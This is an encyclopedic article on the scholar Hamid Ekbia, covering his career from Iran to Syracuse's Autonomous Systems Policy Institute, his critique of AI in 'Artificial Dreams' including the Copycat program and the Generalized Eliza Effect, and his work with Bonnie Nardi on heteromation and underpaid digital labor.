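# Hamid Ekbia: career, books and views on artificial intelligence

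## Career: from electrical engineering to Syracuse University

Hamid Reza Ekbia (born 1955) is an Iranian-American scholar of computing who writes about artificial intelligence, the human labor inside computer systems, and technology policy. He became director of Syracuse University's Autonomous Systems Policy Institute (ASPI) in July 2023 and has led the Academic Alliance for AI Policy (AAAIP), an advisory group of academics, since its launch that October.

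### Engineering, and the return to Iran

Ekbia comes from Mashhad, a large city in northeastern Iran, and belonged to the first class of Alam High School, which opened there in 1969 on an American model. In "The Moon, the Corps, and the War" (2019), an essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books, he describes having eight class-hours a day, three of them for English, and learning history from a volunteer in the Peace Corps, the US government program that sends Americans to work abroad. The history lessons influenced his later work. He wrote to that teacher in 2017 that, although he never became an official historian, deep down he thinks like one, and his books on computing draw heavily on history.

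Alam's graduates could enter Mashhad University without taking the national entrance exam, but the university was not strong in engineering. Ekbia earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from the Abadan Institute of Technology, in southwestern Iran, in 1977 and a master's in the same subject from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1979. He had planned to stay for a doctorate in plasma physics, the study of ionized gases, but instead returned to Iran soon after the revolution that brought down the Shah.

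The Iranian authorities imprisoned Ekbia in the 1980s, an experience he wrote about in the essay "Solace in Solitude" (Los Angeles Review of Books, 2020).

Also in the 1980s, a friend, Shahab Ghavami, gave Ekbia a copy of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the book on minds, machines and self-reference by the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Ekbia recalls in his first book, *Artificial Dreams* (2008), that he was then "desperately looking for exciting ideas" to get through the distress of the time. His turn from engineering toward the study of the mind thus began well before he held an academic post in the subject. The preface to *Artificial Dreams* also thanks students at Ferdowsi University of Mashhad, so at some point he taught in his home city.

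### Indiana: the doctorate and the professorship

Ekbia returned to the United States in 1996 and studied at Indiana University in Bloomington, where Hofstadter taught. He earned a joint doctorate in computer science and cognitive science, which combines psychology, computer science, linguistics, philosophy and neuroscience to study the mind. Neurotree's *Hamid R. Ekbia, Ph.D*, an entry in an online family tree of researchers and their supervisors, dates the doctorate to 2003 and lists Hofstadter as supervisor. His dissertation was titled "AI dreams and discourse: Science and engineering in tension", and his 2008 book also has "dreams" in its title.

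Hofstadter was Ekbia's main influence, but Ekbia also credits David Leake, an AI researcher at Indiana, with starting him on the way to becoming what he calls a "real" AI person. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith showed him how to handle trade-offs in theorizing. He also took ideas from Rob Kling, the scholar most associated with social informatics, which studies how computing and social institutions shape each other. The two wrote a paper on network organizations that appeared in 2005. Tom Gieryn and Lisa Lloyd contributed ideas from science studies and the philosophy of science. This range of influences, unusual for a doctoral student in computer science, helps to explain why someone with two engineering degrees and training in AI went on to write about the field as a critic and historian rather than build systems.

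Ekbia spent a year as a visiting lecturer in Indiana's School of Informatics and then became assistant professor of computer science at the University of Redlands in southern California. By December 2007, when he signed the preface to *Artificial Dreams* in Bloomington, he had returned to Indiana to work in the School of Library and Information Science. He wrote in the preface of the support he had enjoyed at the school "in recent years", so he was not newly appointed. When the book was published in 2008, he was associate professor of information science and cognitive science and was also affiliated with the School of Informatics. He taught social informatics and human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers to suit them.

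Ekbia was promoted to full professor between 2008 and 2017. The author note to Ekbia and Nardi's *Heteromation and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism* (2017) gives his title as Professor of Informatics, Cognitive Science, and International Studies. The title no longer included "information science" because Indiana had merged its library school into the School of Informatics and Computing, where library and information science became a department. *Dr. Pnina Fichman named as new chair of IU ILS*, an announcement on the Asis-l mailing list for information scientists, shows that the merger was complete by June 2014. The combined school had 152 faculty members across Bloomington and Indianapolis and taught subjects ranging from computer science to librarianship. It was later renamed the Luddy School of Informatics, Computing, and Engineering, and most biographies of Ekbia use that name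 for the whole period.

International studies was Ekbia's second teaching field. He lists courses on global development, technology and development, and drone warfare under that heading, and courses on the political economy of computing and on AI and the future of work under informatics. He was a senior fellow at the IFK, a research institute in Vienna, from March to June 2016. The IFK's notice *"The Moon, the Corps, and the War" by Hamid Ekbia*, which drew attention to the 2019 essay, lists him as a professor in the Department of International Studies at Indiana's Hamilton Lugar School. By the end of 2022 he had added data science to his titles.

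Ekbia was also the founding director of Indiana's Center for Research on Mediated Interaction (CROMI). He was its director by 2017 and still held the post when Syracuse hired him. "Mediated interaction" means interaction between people, or between people and machines, through some technology, such as an online marketplace or a drone operator's screen. Ekbia wrote about the topic before the center was named after it. The biographical note in *Artificial Dreams* describes his writings as ranging over humans, machines and the "mediated interactions" between them. On his website, For a Better Future, he calls technology "an indispensable mediator of our social relations". The biographies that mention CROMI don't describe its projects, so it is hard to say how much research the center itself produced.

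On November 9, 2022, during Ekbia's last months at Indiana, the Scientific Council of the University of West Bohemia in Plzeň, Czech Republic, awarded him an honorary doctorate (*doctor honoris causa*). According to the university's press release (Stará, 2022), the council honored his contribution to interdisciplinary research on AI and on its effects on "socio-economic, geopolitical and cultural relationships" in a globalized society. It also honored him for working actively with the university and helping to develop its Department of Philosophy. David Šanc, the dean of the philosophy faculty, nominated him.

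### Syracuse and the Autonomous Systems Policy Institute

On December 14, 2022, Syracuse University announced Ekbia's appointment in *Hamid Ekbia, PhD, Appointed Director of Autonomous Systems Policy Institute* (2022). He joined the faculty as a University Professor on January 3, 2023, and became director of the institute (ASPI) on July 1, 2023. Some biographies treat these steps as a single event in 2022. A University Professor at Syracuse reports directly to the provost, the chief academic officer. The university wanted this arrangement to let him work across its schools, especially with the Maxwell School of Citizenship and Public Affairs and the College of Engineering and Computer Science.

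ASPI was already four years old. Around 2018, several senior academics at Syracuse began to plan a university-wide effort on self-driving vehicles, robots and AI. Jamie Winders, a geographer at the Maxwell School, consulted about 100 industry leaders, advocates and policymakers. She recalls in Syracuse University's *Amid the Rapid Rise of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2023) that they kept telling her hardly anyone was working on how technology and policy intersect, or on public perception and the wider effects on society. The university launched the institute in 2019 to fill that gap, with Winders as founding director, and Ekbia later succeeded her.

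ASPI uses "autonomous system" to mean a machine that can operate with little direct human control. The term covers driverless cars, aerial drones, unmanned vessels and the AI software that increasingly runs them. The institute brings together people who design these systems, people who study the related law and policy, and people who study the social effects. It is part of the Maxwell School but draws members from the whole university. Syracuse University's page *Autonomous Systems Policy Institute* lists the institute's goals as encouraging work across disciplines, pursuing projects on the social, economic and environmental challenges that AI and other new technologies bring, and helping governments, industries and civic organizations write laws and policies.

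Much of this work involves bringing people together. A working group on AI research meets monthly so that computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and others can compare projects. Fellowships give humanities scholars time to develop research and courses on technology. The institute also supports undergraduate courses on subjects from drones to the ethics of emerging technology. In the fall of 2023, Ekbia was to add one called "AI and Humanity: Charting Possible Futures", open to students from any background.

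Two projects by ASPI-affiliated scholars illustrate the institute's policy work. In early 2022, the Syracuse police proposed street cameras that would scan license plates automatically. Johannes Himmelreich, a scholar of technology ethics and a senior research associate at ASPI, sat on the working group of city employees and residents that reviewed the plan. The group approved the cameras on the condition that the police use the data only to identify vehicles and people that are part of an active criminal investigation or reported missing, not use it for immigration enforcement, and delete it after a set time. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist also at ASPI, designed a public deliberation experiment for the summer of 2023 in which 40 randomly chosen US adults would spend 40 hours learning about AI from computer scientists, ethicists and social scientists, and then discuss how to classify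 the risks of AI systems. A fellowship from the philanthropic organization Schmidt Futures, worth up to $200,000 over two years, paid for her research.

Himmelreich's working group and Zhang's fellowship both fit the aim Ekbia set out when he took over, which was to give ordinary users a say in what technology enters their homes and workplaces. Neither is his achievement, because the group met before he arrived and Zhang won her fellowship independently. Ekbia calls himself a "poet of technology", partly because "Po.E.T." can stand for the policy and ethics of technology.

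Syracuse University has published different figures for the institute's size. In December 2022 it counted 20 core faculty members and more than 130 whom the institute engaged in some way. A few months later it reported more than 60 affiliated researchers. These figures measure different degrees of involvement, so they do not show whether the institute grew or shrank. ASPI is more a network of professors with posts elsewhere in the university than a research center with a large staff of its own.

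In 2024 the institute became an inaugural member of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organizations that the federal government formed to help develop ways to test AI and make it safer. Membership gave the institute a place in technical discussions about standards, but no regulatory power.

### The Academic Alliance for AI Policy

Ekbia's main addition in his first year as director was the AAAIP, an organization that reached beyond Syracuse. ASPI and the university's Institute for Democracy, Journalism and Citizenship launched it at a two-day symposium in Washington, D.C., that opened on October 26, 2023. Armas (2023), in *University Leaders Launch AI Academic Alliance, Convene AI Symposium in Washington*, described it as an advisory body for lawmakers and others who want to regulate AI or understand it better, which would also put journalists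 in touch with AI experts. Ekbia, its founding director, presented it as a way for academics to help close the gaps in knowledge and accountability that he blamed on slow regulation in the United States.

The alliance's steering committee included members from Cornell, Duke, Indiana, Oregon State, Purdue and Ohio State universities and from the universities of California and Illinois. Ekbia and Delali Kumavie, a scholar of English, represented Syracuse. The alliance was still being formed at its launch and planned to add leaders from schools and community colleges, which is unusual because most groups that advise on AI draw on research universities and industry. By 2024 it was testifying on legislation, supporting a Massachusetts bill against using AI to interfere in elections. In November of that year it took part in a public webinar on misinformation and deepfakes, which are realistic fake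 images, video or audio.

### Current post and affiliations

Two undated speaker biographies from the same conference website name Ekbia as director of ASPI but differ on his affiliations within the university. *Hamid Ekbia* lists the Maxwell School and the School of Information Studies. *Dr. Hamid Ekbia* also gives the Maxwell School as his workplace, but its text affiliates him with the Falk College, Syracuse's college of sport. This is unexpected for a scholar of AI and capitalism, and probably reflects a University Professor's freedom to attach himself to different schools. Syracuse University's *Ekbia Presents at AI and Sport Analytics Event* (2025) reports that on May 21, 2025 he and Rodney Paul, a professor of sport management at Falk, discussed AI and sports statistics before about 100 alumni in Los Angeles. The biography that mentions Falk still gives his subject as the social philosophy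 and political economy of AI and computing, which doesn't suggest that he has changed fields.

It is less certain that he still directs ASPI in late 2026. Syracuse lists no successor on the institute's page, but the latest dated event there is the November 2024 webinar, and the speaker biographies are undated.

### Books

Ekbia has published one book alone and three with colleagues, and another is forthcoming. In 2019 he was also finishing a memoir, *Pebble in the Stream*.

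- **2008:** *Artificial Dreams: The Quest for Non-Biological Intelligence* (Cambridge University Press), a critique of AI from the standpoint of cognitive science.
- **2016:** *Big Data Is Not a Monolith* (MIT Press), a collection on large-scale data, edited with Cassidy Sugimoto and Michael Mattioli.
- **2017:** *Heteromation and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism* (MIT Press), with Bonnie Nardi, on the free and low-cost labor from which computer networks draw profit.
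- **2022 (2023 in some lists):** *Universal Access and Its Asymmetries* (MIT Press), with Harmeet Sawhney, a history of universal access over the past two centuries.
- **Forthcoming:** *Let Us Calculate: Humanity and the Project of AI* (Columbia University Press).

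## Hofstadter's research group and the argument of "Artificial Dreams"

Ekbia earned his doctorate in Hofstadter's group at Indiana University, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition (CRCC), also called the Fluid Analogies Research Group. The group wrote small computer programs to study how people form concepts and see analogies. Indiana University's *CRCC/FARG Publications* lists *Artificial Dreams* among the books by the group's doctoral students, with Melanie Mitchell's account of an analogy program and David Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind*. Ekbia's book is about AI as a field, while the other students' books present a program or theory of their own.

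### A letter puzzle and its answers

Ekbia's book examines Copycat more closely than any of the group's other programs. Copycat solves puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, how should iijjkk change in the same way?" Hofstadter began the project in 1983. Mitchell worked on it with him for six years, starting at the University of Michigan, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021).

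In *Copycat*, the book's ninth chapter, Ekbia (2008) lists nine answers that the program gives. Each follows from a different reading of the change from abc to abd.

| Answer | Rule that produces it |
|---|---|
| iijjll | Replace the last group of letters with the next letter of the alphabet |
| iijjkl | Replace the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet |
| iijjdd | Replace the last group with d's |
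| iijjkd | Replace the last letter with d |
| iikjkk | Replace the third letter with the next letter of the alphabet |
| iidjkk | Replace the third letter with d |
| iijjkk | Replace every c with d (there are none) |
| abd | Replace the whole string with abd |
| aabbdd | Replace the whole string with abd, doubled |

Logic does not single out one of these answers as correct. In *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, Mitchell and Hofstadter argue that iijjkl is rigid because it doesn't reflect how closely iijjkk resembles abc once its letters are grouped into pairs. To get iijjll, the solver has to let the concept "letter" slip into the related concept "group of letters". The group wanted to explain such slippages, which it considered central to human thought.

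In *The Copycat Project*, a chapter of the group's 1995 anthology, Hofstadter and Mitchell describe how the program works. The Slipnet, a network of about 60 concepts, records how close concepts such as "letter", "group" and "successor" are to each other. The Workspace holds the puzzle's letters and the structures that the program builds on them. Small pieces of code called codelets build these structures. One might propose a bond between the two k's, another might estimate how well the bond fits with existing ones, and another might build it. The program picks the next codelet by weighted chance, and no central routine directs the work. As structures accumulate, the matching concepts become more active and the distances in the Slipnet change, which makes some slippages more likely.

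"Temperature" is a number that measures how little order the program has found. It starts high, falls as the structures become more numerous and more coherent, and rises again if they break up. It also controls how random the program's choices are. If one object in the Workspace is twice as prominent as another, a codelet at a middling temperature is twice as likely to choose the more prominent one. At a very high temperature the odds are almost even, and at a very low one they are much better than two to one. The program therefore explores widely at first and narrows its choices later.

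Hofstadter and Mitchell realized only after building this mechanism that the final temperature could also serve as a rough rating of the answer. A lower temperature means that more coherent structure supports the answer. A modern version of the program, fargonauts' *Copycat*, gives sample results for ppqqrr, a puzzle with the same pattern as iijjkk. In ten runs it produced ppqqss six times, with an average final temperature of 23.4, and ppqqrs four times, with an average of 37.3. So ppqqss, which treats the letters as pairs, rated better, although it took about twice as long to reach. Ten runs are too few to say much about how often each answer comes up.

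Temperature measures the program's "satisfaction" only in this technical sense. It does not show whether people also prefer the low-temperature answers, so Hofstadter and Mitchell ran surveys to find out. They also meant the letter puzzles to represent thought in general, with "successor" standing for any relationship, such as "parent of" or "neighbor of", but the puzzles alone could not establish that generality. Burns and Holyoak (1994) pointed out that Copycat solves only letter-string problems, which made it hard to compare with ACME, a rival model of analogy designed for different problems.

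### From the dissertation to the book

Ekbia had owned *Gödel, Escher, Bach* since the 1980s, and in the preface to *Artificial Dreams* he traces the "original dream" behind the book to Hofstadter's writings. He also credits Hofstadter with cultivating his skepticism toward unfounded claims and with insisting on simple, accessible prose. He says he learned from Brian Cantwell Smith how to be "deeply committed but openly skeptical at the same time", which is a fair description of his attitude to AI in the book.

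The subtitle of Ekbia's 2003 dissertation, "Science and engineering in tension", became the heading of the section in the prologue to *Artificial Dreams* that sets out his central argument. The book's bibliography also lists two talks he gave to the Society for Social Studies of Science as a doctoral student: "Once Again, Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads" (2001) and "AI's Disparity Syndrome" (2002). The prologue cites the 2001 talk for its claim that AI moves in cycles of fashion, and the "disparity" of the 2002 title reappears there as a gap between word and deed. Ekbia was thus trying out a critique of AI on people who study science as well as AI researchers.

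### The argument of the book

Ekbia starts from the claim that AI is three practices at once: engineering, which builds working systems; science, which tries to explain the human mind; and a way of talking, which describes what the systems do in psychological words such as "learn", "plan" or "understand".

Ekbia's next point, which is well supported, is that engineering and science have different standards of success. An engineer's system only has to work, while a theory of human behavior has to account for how people seek truth, follow rules, pursue goals and care about what is good or beautiful. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, saw no need to separate the two and said that AI was both. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, shows why the separation matters. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter grants that it plays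 very good chess but denies that this reveals anything about how people play. Hoffman (2015), in *Social Studies of Science*, also finds a deep tension in AI between inquiry into human-level intelligence and the practical work of programming.

Psychological language is supposed to connect the two. If a program "understands" stories, then building it seems to explain understanding. Researchers also translate in the other direction, describing people as complex machines. Ekbia complains that AI researchers often use psychological terms without attending to how vague they are. Each new layer of metaphor then makes it harder to see what a program does, which widens the gap between the two. He doesn't object to metaphor itself, and he allows that analogy may be the core of human thought. He quotes the computing pioneer Charles Babbage, who in 1838 knowingly used mental terms for mechanical operations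 because they were convenient.

Ekbia argues that the result is a history of revolutions that fade. A new approach starts from the claim that intelligence is "nothing but" one thing and "has nothing to do with" another. When that claim proves too extreme, the approach is reduced to a limited reform and absorbed into mainstream AI, often with the old assumptions intact. His evidence includes a table of eight approaches, five of which appear here in simplified form.

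| Approach | Intelligence is nothing but | It has nothing to do with |
|---|---|---|
| Physical symbol systems | Manipulating tokens | The body and the environment |
| Case-based | Remembering earlier cases | Logic |
| Connectionist (neural networks) | Neuron-like computation | Symbols and rules |
| Dynamical | Continuous change of state | Step-by-step computation and internal representations |
| Neo-robotic | Physical interaction | Internal representations |

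These claims can't all be true, because several approaches rule out what another takes to be the whole of intelligence. But the entries are Ekbia's summaries of each school, and at least one is more extreme than his fuller account. The entry for case-based AI denies any connection with logic, while his chapter on that school, *Coach and Chef*, describes it as challenging formal logic and promoting "a different kind of reasoning than deductive inference" (Ekbia, 2008).

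The claim that AI researchers' vocabulary caused the cycles of enthusiasm and disappointment is weaker still. Changes in funding or the limits of the computers available at the time could also have caused them, and Ekbia himself says that institutional, cultural and economic forces contributed heavily. The table shows that AI researchers made sweeping claims, but not that their vocabulary had this effect.

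Ekbia uses "dream" to mean something that "motivates inquiry, drives action, and invites commitment", and he says explicitly that he doesn't mean an illusion. He traces the dream of making things in the human image back to ritual and religion, and expects it to last whether AI succeeds or fails. The book's stated goal is to separate the dreams that AI has realized or could realize from those that exist only in the way people talk.

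Ekbia judges an AI project more by how well the claims made for it match what it does than by its size or sophistication. Following the AI researcher Philip Agre, he calls this approach "technical-critical practice", because the critic has to understand how the programs work.

Ekbia's argument doesn't depend on machines being unable to think. In the prologue, he distinguishes it from the work of two philosophers who criticized AI more directly. Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI missed the bodily skills people use to get around in the world, and John Searle argued that the symbols in AI systems have no meaning for the systems themselves. Ekbia calls his own critique "reflexive", meaning that it comes from within the field. In the epilogue, he says that he aims "to contribute, rather than refute" (Ekbia, 2008).

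### The Generalized Eliza Effect and the attribution fallacy

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a primitive chatbot that some users took for an intelligent partner. AI researchers named the "Eliza effect" after it. Ekbia extends the idea beyond conversation to programs that appear to cook, watch football or compose in the style of Chopin. His "Generalized Eliza Effect" is the power of AI programs to make casual observers overrate them. The "attribution fallacy" is people's readiness to accept uncritically the suggestion that a program is dealing with real-world situations.

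Ekbia gives the example of a program that supposedly explains why a shuttle launch failed. He says the program may contain little more than a few variables whose names suggest rockets and launch pads, but people assume it has a model of the event roughly comparable to their own. The names produce the Generalized Eliza Effect. Observers who conclude that the program is reasoning about an actual shuttle commit the attribution fallacy.

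One way to test the example is to replace every suggestive name in the code with a meaningless label. If the program runs exactly as before but no longer seems to be about a shuttle, the reader supplied the richness. The test has limits, because a program that received real sensor readings from the launch and found the faulty part would be dealing with a real-world situation, whatever its variables were called. It would not be a fallacy to believe that, but it would still be a mistake to think the program pictured the launch as a person does. Ekbia doesn't name the shuttle program in the prologue, so the example illustrates his distinction but isn't evidence of how often people make the mistake.

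Ekbia puts most of the blame on researchers, who rarely warn readers how small their programs' worlds are. Some have too much invested in their projects, and some fall for the effect themselves. He also admits that he chose some old or minor programs because weak programs show human susceptibility most clearly. That is reasonable for a study of observers, but it makes the book a less reliable guide to how good AI was in 2008.

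### Whether the book spares Copycat

*Artificial Dreams* criticizes Copycat even though Hofstadter supervised the dissertation behind the book and Ekbia dedicated the book partly to "Doug". The Copycat chapter is subtitled "Hofstadter's Romantic Dream" and credits the program with only a "minute" degree of creativity.

Even so, Copycat fits the book's standard unusually well. Ekbia praises projects that start with small, well-understood domains, as CRCC's did. He also names Hofstadter's earlier criticism of AI as one of the models for his own. Hofstadter and Mitchell are open about how tiny Copycat's letter world is, and they warn that when the program seems to pursue a goal, the goal is an outside observer's interpretation.

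Other parts of their account are open to Ekbia's criticism. They write of the program's "personality" and say that it "tends to resist" using numbers. They present the project as simulating "the very crux of human cognition", a very large claim for a program that rearranges letters. Ekbia sometimes talks the same way. In one figure caption, he writes that Copycat evaluates "its satisfaction" by means of temperature, with quotation marks around "temperature" but not around "satisfaction". He did criticize his supervisor's program, but he was easier on its vocabulary than his own argument required.

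### Reviews

Charles Tappert of Pace University, writing in the library journal *CHOICE*, called the book interesting and entertaining and rated it "Highly Recommended". He considered its classification and history of the different views of AI a major contribution. In *PsycCRITIQUES* (2009), Michael Palij praised its clear style, breadth and references, and expected it to interest cognitive psychologists who had not kept up with AI. Both judgments come from excerpts the publisher selected, and a publisher is unlikely to select serious objections. The excerpts recommend the book as a survey but don't discuss its claim that psychological language widens the gap between engineering and science, so they are little help in judging the central argument.

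### The argument and AI in 2026

In 2007 Ekbia wrote that AI had "failed tremendously, making false promises", though he also credited it with real accomplishments. That was a defensible judgment of the previous fifty years, but it would have been a badly wrong prediction for the next twenty. AI systems now solve open mathematical problems and complete long software tasks, which refutes any general doubt about performance that a reader might have taken from the book.

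Neural networks, the "connectionist" approach in Ekbia's table, are a large exception to the pattern of revolutions fading into minor reforms. They now dominate the field and include today's language models.

The success of language models also changes how the Generalized Eliza Effect works. The programs Ekbia discussed typically had a tiny world built by hand, with labels that suggested more than the code contained. The journalist Robert Wright (2026) recalls that in 1983 he assumed, as most people in AI did, that a human would have to explain the meanings of words to a machine. Language models begin training with nothing like a dictionary, and nobody builds the meanings in, so the complaint about suggestive variable names doesn't apply to them. It is also no fallacy to say that a language model is dealing with a real-world situation when it repairs real software.

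The book's distinction between a working system and a theory of mind still holds. A correct proof fully meets the engineering standard, however the system found it. It doesn't show that the system reasoned as a mathematician would, or whether "understands" and "wants" are the right words for it. Success at many different tasks is better evidence of something like understanding than a single scripted program could be, but researchers have to test the psychological description separately.

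Copycat's puzzles show what such a test might look like. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, was already "quite decent" at them in Mitchell's tests, according to *Mechanistic interpretability of LLM analogy making*. Keith Holyoak, co-author of the 1994 criticism of Copycat, has since written in The Psychologist that it is now a serious question whether AI has equaled or passed human skill at analogy. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) describes an experiment that gave 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models letter puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then in the Greek alphabet and in a list of symbols. Changing the alphabet helps separate a general grasp of the pattern from familiarity with the usual letters, so the design addresses Ekbia's question in a way that a count of correct answers cannot. The models date from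 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter, who taught Ekbia to distrust large claims about AI, has publicly revised his views. He had vigorously criticized GPT-3 and its predecessor, as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* recounts, though he had privately voiced some of his newer worries since at least 2014. In the 2023 podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he told Kim that he had once expected anything close to a human mind to take hundreds of years. He said that some of his core beliefs were now collapsing and that he feared AI would soon eclipse humanity.

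Hofstadter also changed his mind about whether chatbots' words have meaning. Symbols have meaning, he argued, when they track things in the world coherently over a long time, and chatbots' words increasingly do. He therefore felt that he had to attribute meaning to them, and then ideas, thinking and "some degree of consciousness". He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knew how far along it current systems were. Ekbia's book warns that experts fall for the Eliza effect too, which is a reason for caution here. But Hofstadter offered a criterion that others can examine, which goes beyond the uncritical acceptance that Ekbia called a fallacy.

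By 2025 Hofstadter was more guarded about machine consciousness but no less afraid of AI. In June he told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that humanity was "playing with fire". The next month, in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Marcus published Hofstadter's letter to a reader who believed that a chatbot had shown signs of consciousness. In the letter, quoted in Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious*, Hofstadter warned the reader about "the power of the Eliza effect" and pointed out that language models have absorbed thousands of stories about conscious robots. He wrote that being an "I" is about having experiences in the physical world, such as suffering, joy and fear of death. He was denying that a machine's fluent talk about consciousness is good evidence that it has any, but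 he had not returned to his old doubts about what AI can do.

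## Heteromation and the economics of computing

In the early 2000s, before *Artificial Dreams* appeared, Ekbia used the collapse of the energy company Enron to study how computers and markets affect each other. He did some of this work with Rob Kling. At Indiana, his main subject then shifted from how AI researchers describe minds to who does the work inside computer systems and who profits from it.

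### From Enron to the political economy of computing

In *Network Organizations* (2005), Ekbia and Kling examined the "network enterprise", the sociologist Manuel Castells's term for a company that uses information technology to link suppliers, partners and customers around particular projects. Castells and many management scholars assumed that trust and voluntary cooperation hold such networks together. Enron fit their description about as well as Cisco, which was Castells's main success story. Enron had roughly 1,800 partnerships and did 60% of its trades over the internet. In December 2001 it became the largest American company to go bankrupt until then.

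Ekbia and Kling argued that the usual theory covers only the producing firm and omits its banks, auditors and investors. Enron's banks lent it money, traded its shares and employed the analysts who rated its performance, so they had reason to protect its reputation. Large creditors also saw inside information that small investors did not. Ekbia and Kling therefore proposed a model in which links range from full trust to deception and coercion, with cooperation as one special case. The model is broad enough to describe almost any network. It is useful for deciding what to look at, but it doesn't predict which company will fail.

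Ekbia's article *How IT Mediates Organizations* (2004) dealt with Enron's part in California's energy crisis. He argued that information technology increases the power of some market actors to impose events on others. His interest in economics thus began early, but it took time to become his main subject. A ProQuest list of his publications includes a 2010 survey of fifty years of AI research, while labor, value and Marx recur in the titles from 2014 onward.

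His co-author on most of this work was Bonnie Nardi, a professor of informatics at the University of California, Irvine, who had written an ethnography of the online game World of Warcraft. In *The Political Economy of Computing*, Ekbia and Nardi (2015) argued that researchers in human–computer interaction neglected value (how systems create wealth), class (who owns the means of producing it), labor (who does the work, with or without pay) and social control (how technology monitors and steers people). They said designers should ask who benefits most from a system and whom it leaves behind. They complained that most smartphone apps help people find good restaurants but not good jobs. This is only an illustration, since they didn't count any apps.

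A year later, in *Social Inequality and HCI*, Ekbia and Nardi questioned the idea that technology companies simply meet "user needs". They drew on Marx's remark that production creates the consumer as well as the product. A designer who says that people need an app may be describing a want that the industry produced.

### What heteromation means

Ekbia and Nardi introduced their best-known term, heteromation, in *Heteromation and its (dis)contents* (2014). Automation, they wrote, aimed to keep people out of a system at nearly every point, whereas heteromation hands critical tasks back to users, without whom the system would not work. In their 2017 book, they define heteromation as drawing economic value out of cheap or unpaid work that people do through computer networks. This definition is harder to apply to Wikipedia. The encyclopedia depends on its users, as the 2014 description requires,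 but a nonprofit runs it, so it is less clear who extracts the value.

The book divides the history of computing into automation, augmentation and heteromation. A supermarket checkout shows the difference. A system that bills shoppers automatically as they leave the store automates the cashier's job. A barcode scanner augments the cashier, who works faster and still draws a wage. At a self-service till, shoppers scan their own goods and the store saves the wage, which is heteromation. Ekbia says companies use people in this way partly because people can do things that machines cannot, or that machines could do only with software that would cost too much.

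The book distinguishes five kinds of heteromated labor.

| Kind of labor | Case | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Communicative | Livestreams | Viewers take part and so add value to the broadcast |
| Cognitive | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Workers complete small online tasks |
| Creative | Video games | Players make content and build communities that help sell the game |
| Emotional | Paro, a robot seal for elder care | Caregivers coax residents to engage with it |
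| Organizing | Citizen science | Volunteers collect and process research data |

Lilly Irani, who has studied Mechanical Turk and helped build a tool for its workers, reviewed the book in *What is digital labor and how does it change us?* (2021). Marketers present the robot seal Paro as a companion, but Irani writes that Ekbia and Nardi report elderly people engage with it only when caregivers prod them. Crediting the seal alone with the companionship is close to the attribution fallacy. The case is less convincing as an example of unpaid labor, because caregivers usually earn wages and the robot gives them a rest from conversation.

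The book's chapter on emotional labor gives a stronger example, Brazil's "self-service" banking kiosks. Shop owners and internet café workers do much of what a paid teller would do. They show customers how to use the machines, make repairs and give advice on other matters. Irani writes that they receive no share of the value their help creates for the banks, and that they help out of civic feeling and attachment to the people they serve.

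### Microtasks in numbers

On Mechanical Turk, a company or researcher posts small jobs, such as labeling a picture, and sets a price for each. Workers choose jobs and send back the results. Nardi and Ekbia (2017), in *Automation and Heteromation*, put workers' earnings at about $2.00 an hour and noted that many need the money for basic living expenses. At two cents a task, earning that much would mean finishing one every 36 seconds.

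For comparison, *From Form to Content* (Ekbia and Nardi, 2018) uses Starbucks as an example of poor pay, citing an average wage of $9.43 an hour for employees below manager from a 2016 report. At that rate, fifty 40-hour weeks bring in $18,860. A microworker earning $2.00 an hour would make $4,000 for the same hours, about a fifth as much, without the benefits that Starbucks offers.

The buyer keeps the finished labels, and Amazon charges the buyer a fee for running the marketplace. The worker has no claim on whatever the buyer makes with the labels. But the $2.00 figure measures the worker's pay, not the buyer's gain. A label that costs two cents could be worth three cents or a dollar to the buyer, and the worker's pay would be equally low. The evidence that microworkers earn very little is therefore much better than the evidence about how much others profit from them.

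### The argument and its critics

The case for treating heteromation as a serious economic problem has five steps:

1. People do things in computer networks that make money for companies.
2. The companies keep most of the money, and the people get little or none.
3. Companies draw people in by making the activity enjoyable or hard to avoid.
4. Much of this labor replaces jobs that came with wages and social insurance.
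5. Heteromation is therefore a new way of accumulating capital, and economic policy should deal with the terms of such work as well as with jobs lost to machines.

Companies profit from what their users contribute. Yelp, for example, would have little to sell without its reviewers. Berg (2017), reviewing the book in the International Labour Review, opens with two American lawsuits over such contributions. In one, a user accused Google of profiting from text that people transcribed to prove to websites that they were human. In the other, Yelp reviewers asked for the minimum wage. However, existing law may not treat reviewers as employees, even if a company's profits depend on their reviews.

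The claim about lost jobs holds for only part of this labor. Customers at self-service tills do work that cashiers did for a wage, but writing online reviews is mostly new work, and Nardi and Ekbia themselves describe some heteromated labor as unpaid from the start.

Kieron O'Hara, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University of Southampton, praised the book's originality and prose but objected to its picture of users. In *Pity the Poor Engineer*, he pointed out that some of this work is fun and nobody forces people to do it. He said Ekbia and Nardi don't seriously consider that most people may knowingly prefer life under capitalism to the alternatives on offer. He also saw a practical problem, since a regulator would have to stop the exploitation without stopping the fun.

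Ekbia and Nardi had already answered part of this in 2015. They argued that accounts of enjoyable online collaboration focus too narrowly on short-term emotional rewards, and that over time free content lowers the earnings of people who used to make a living from such work. This is a good reply to the claim that unpaid work harms nobody, but it shows that other workers are harmed, not that a contented contributor is a victim.

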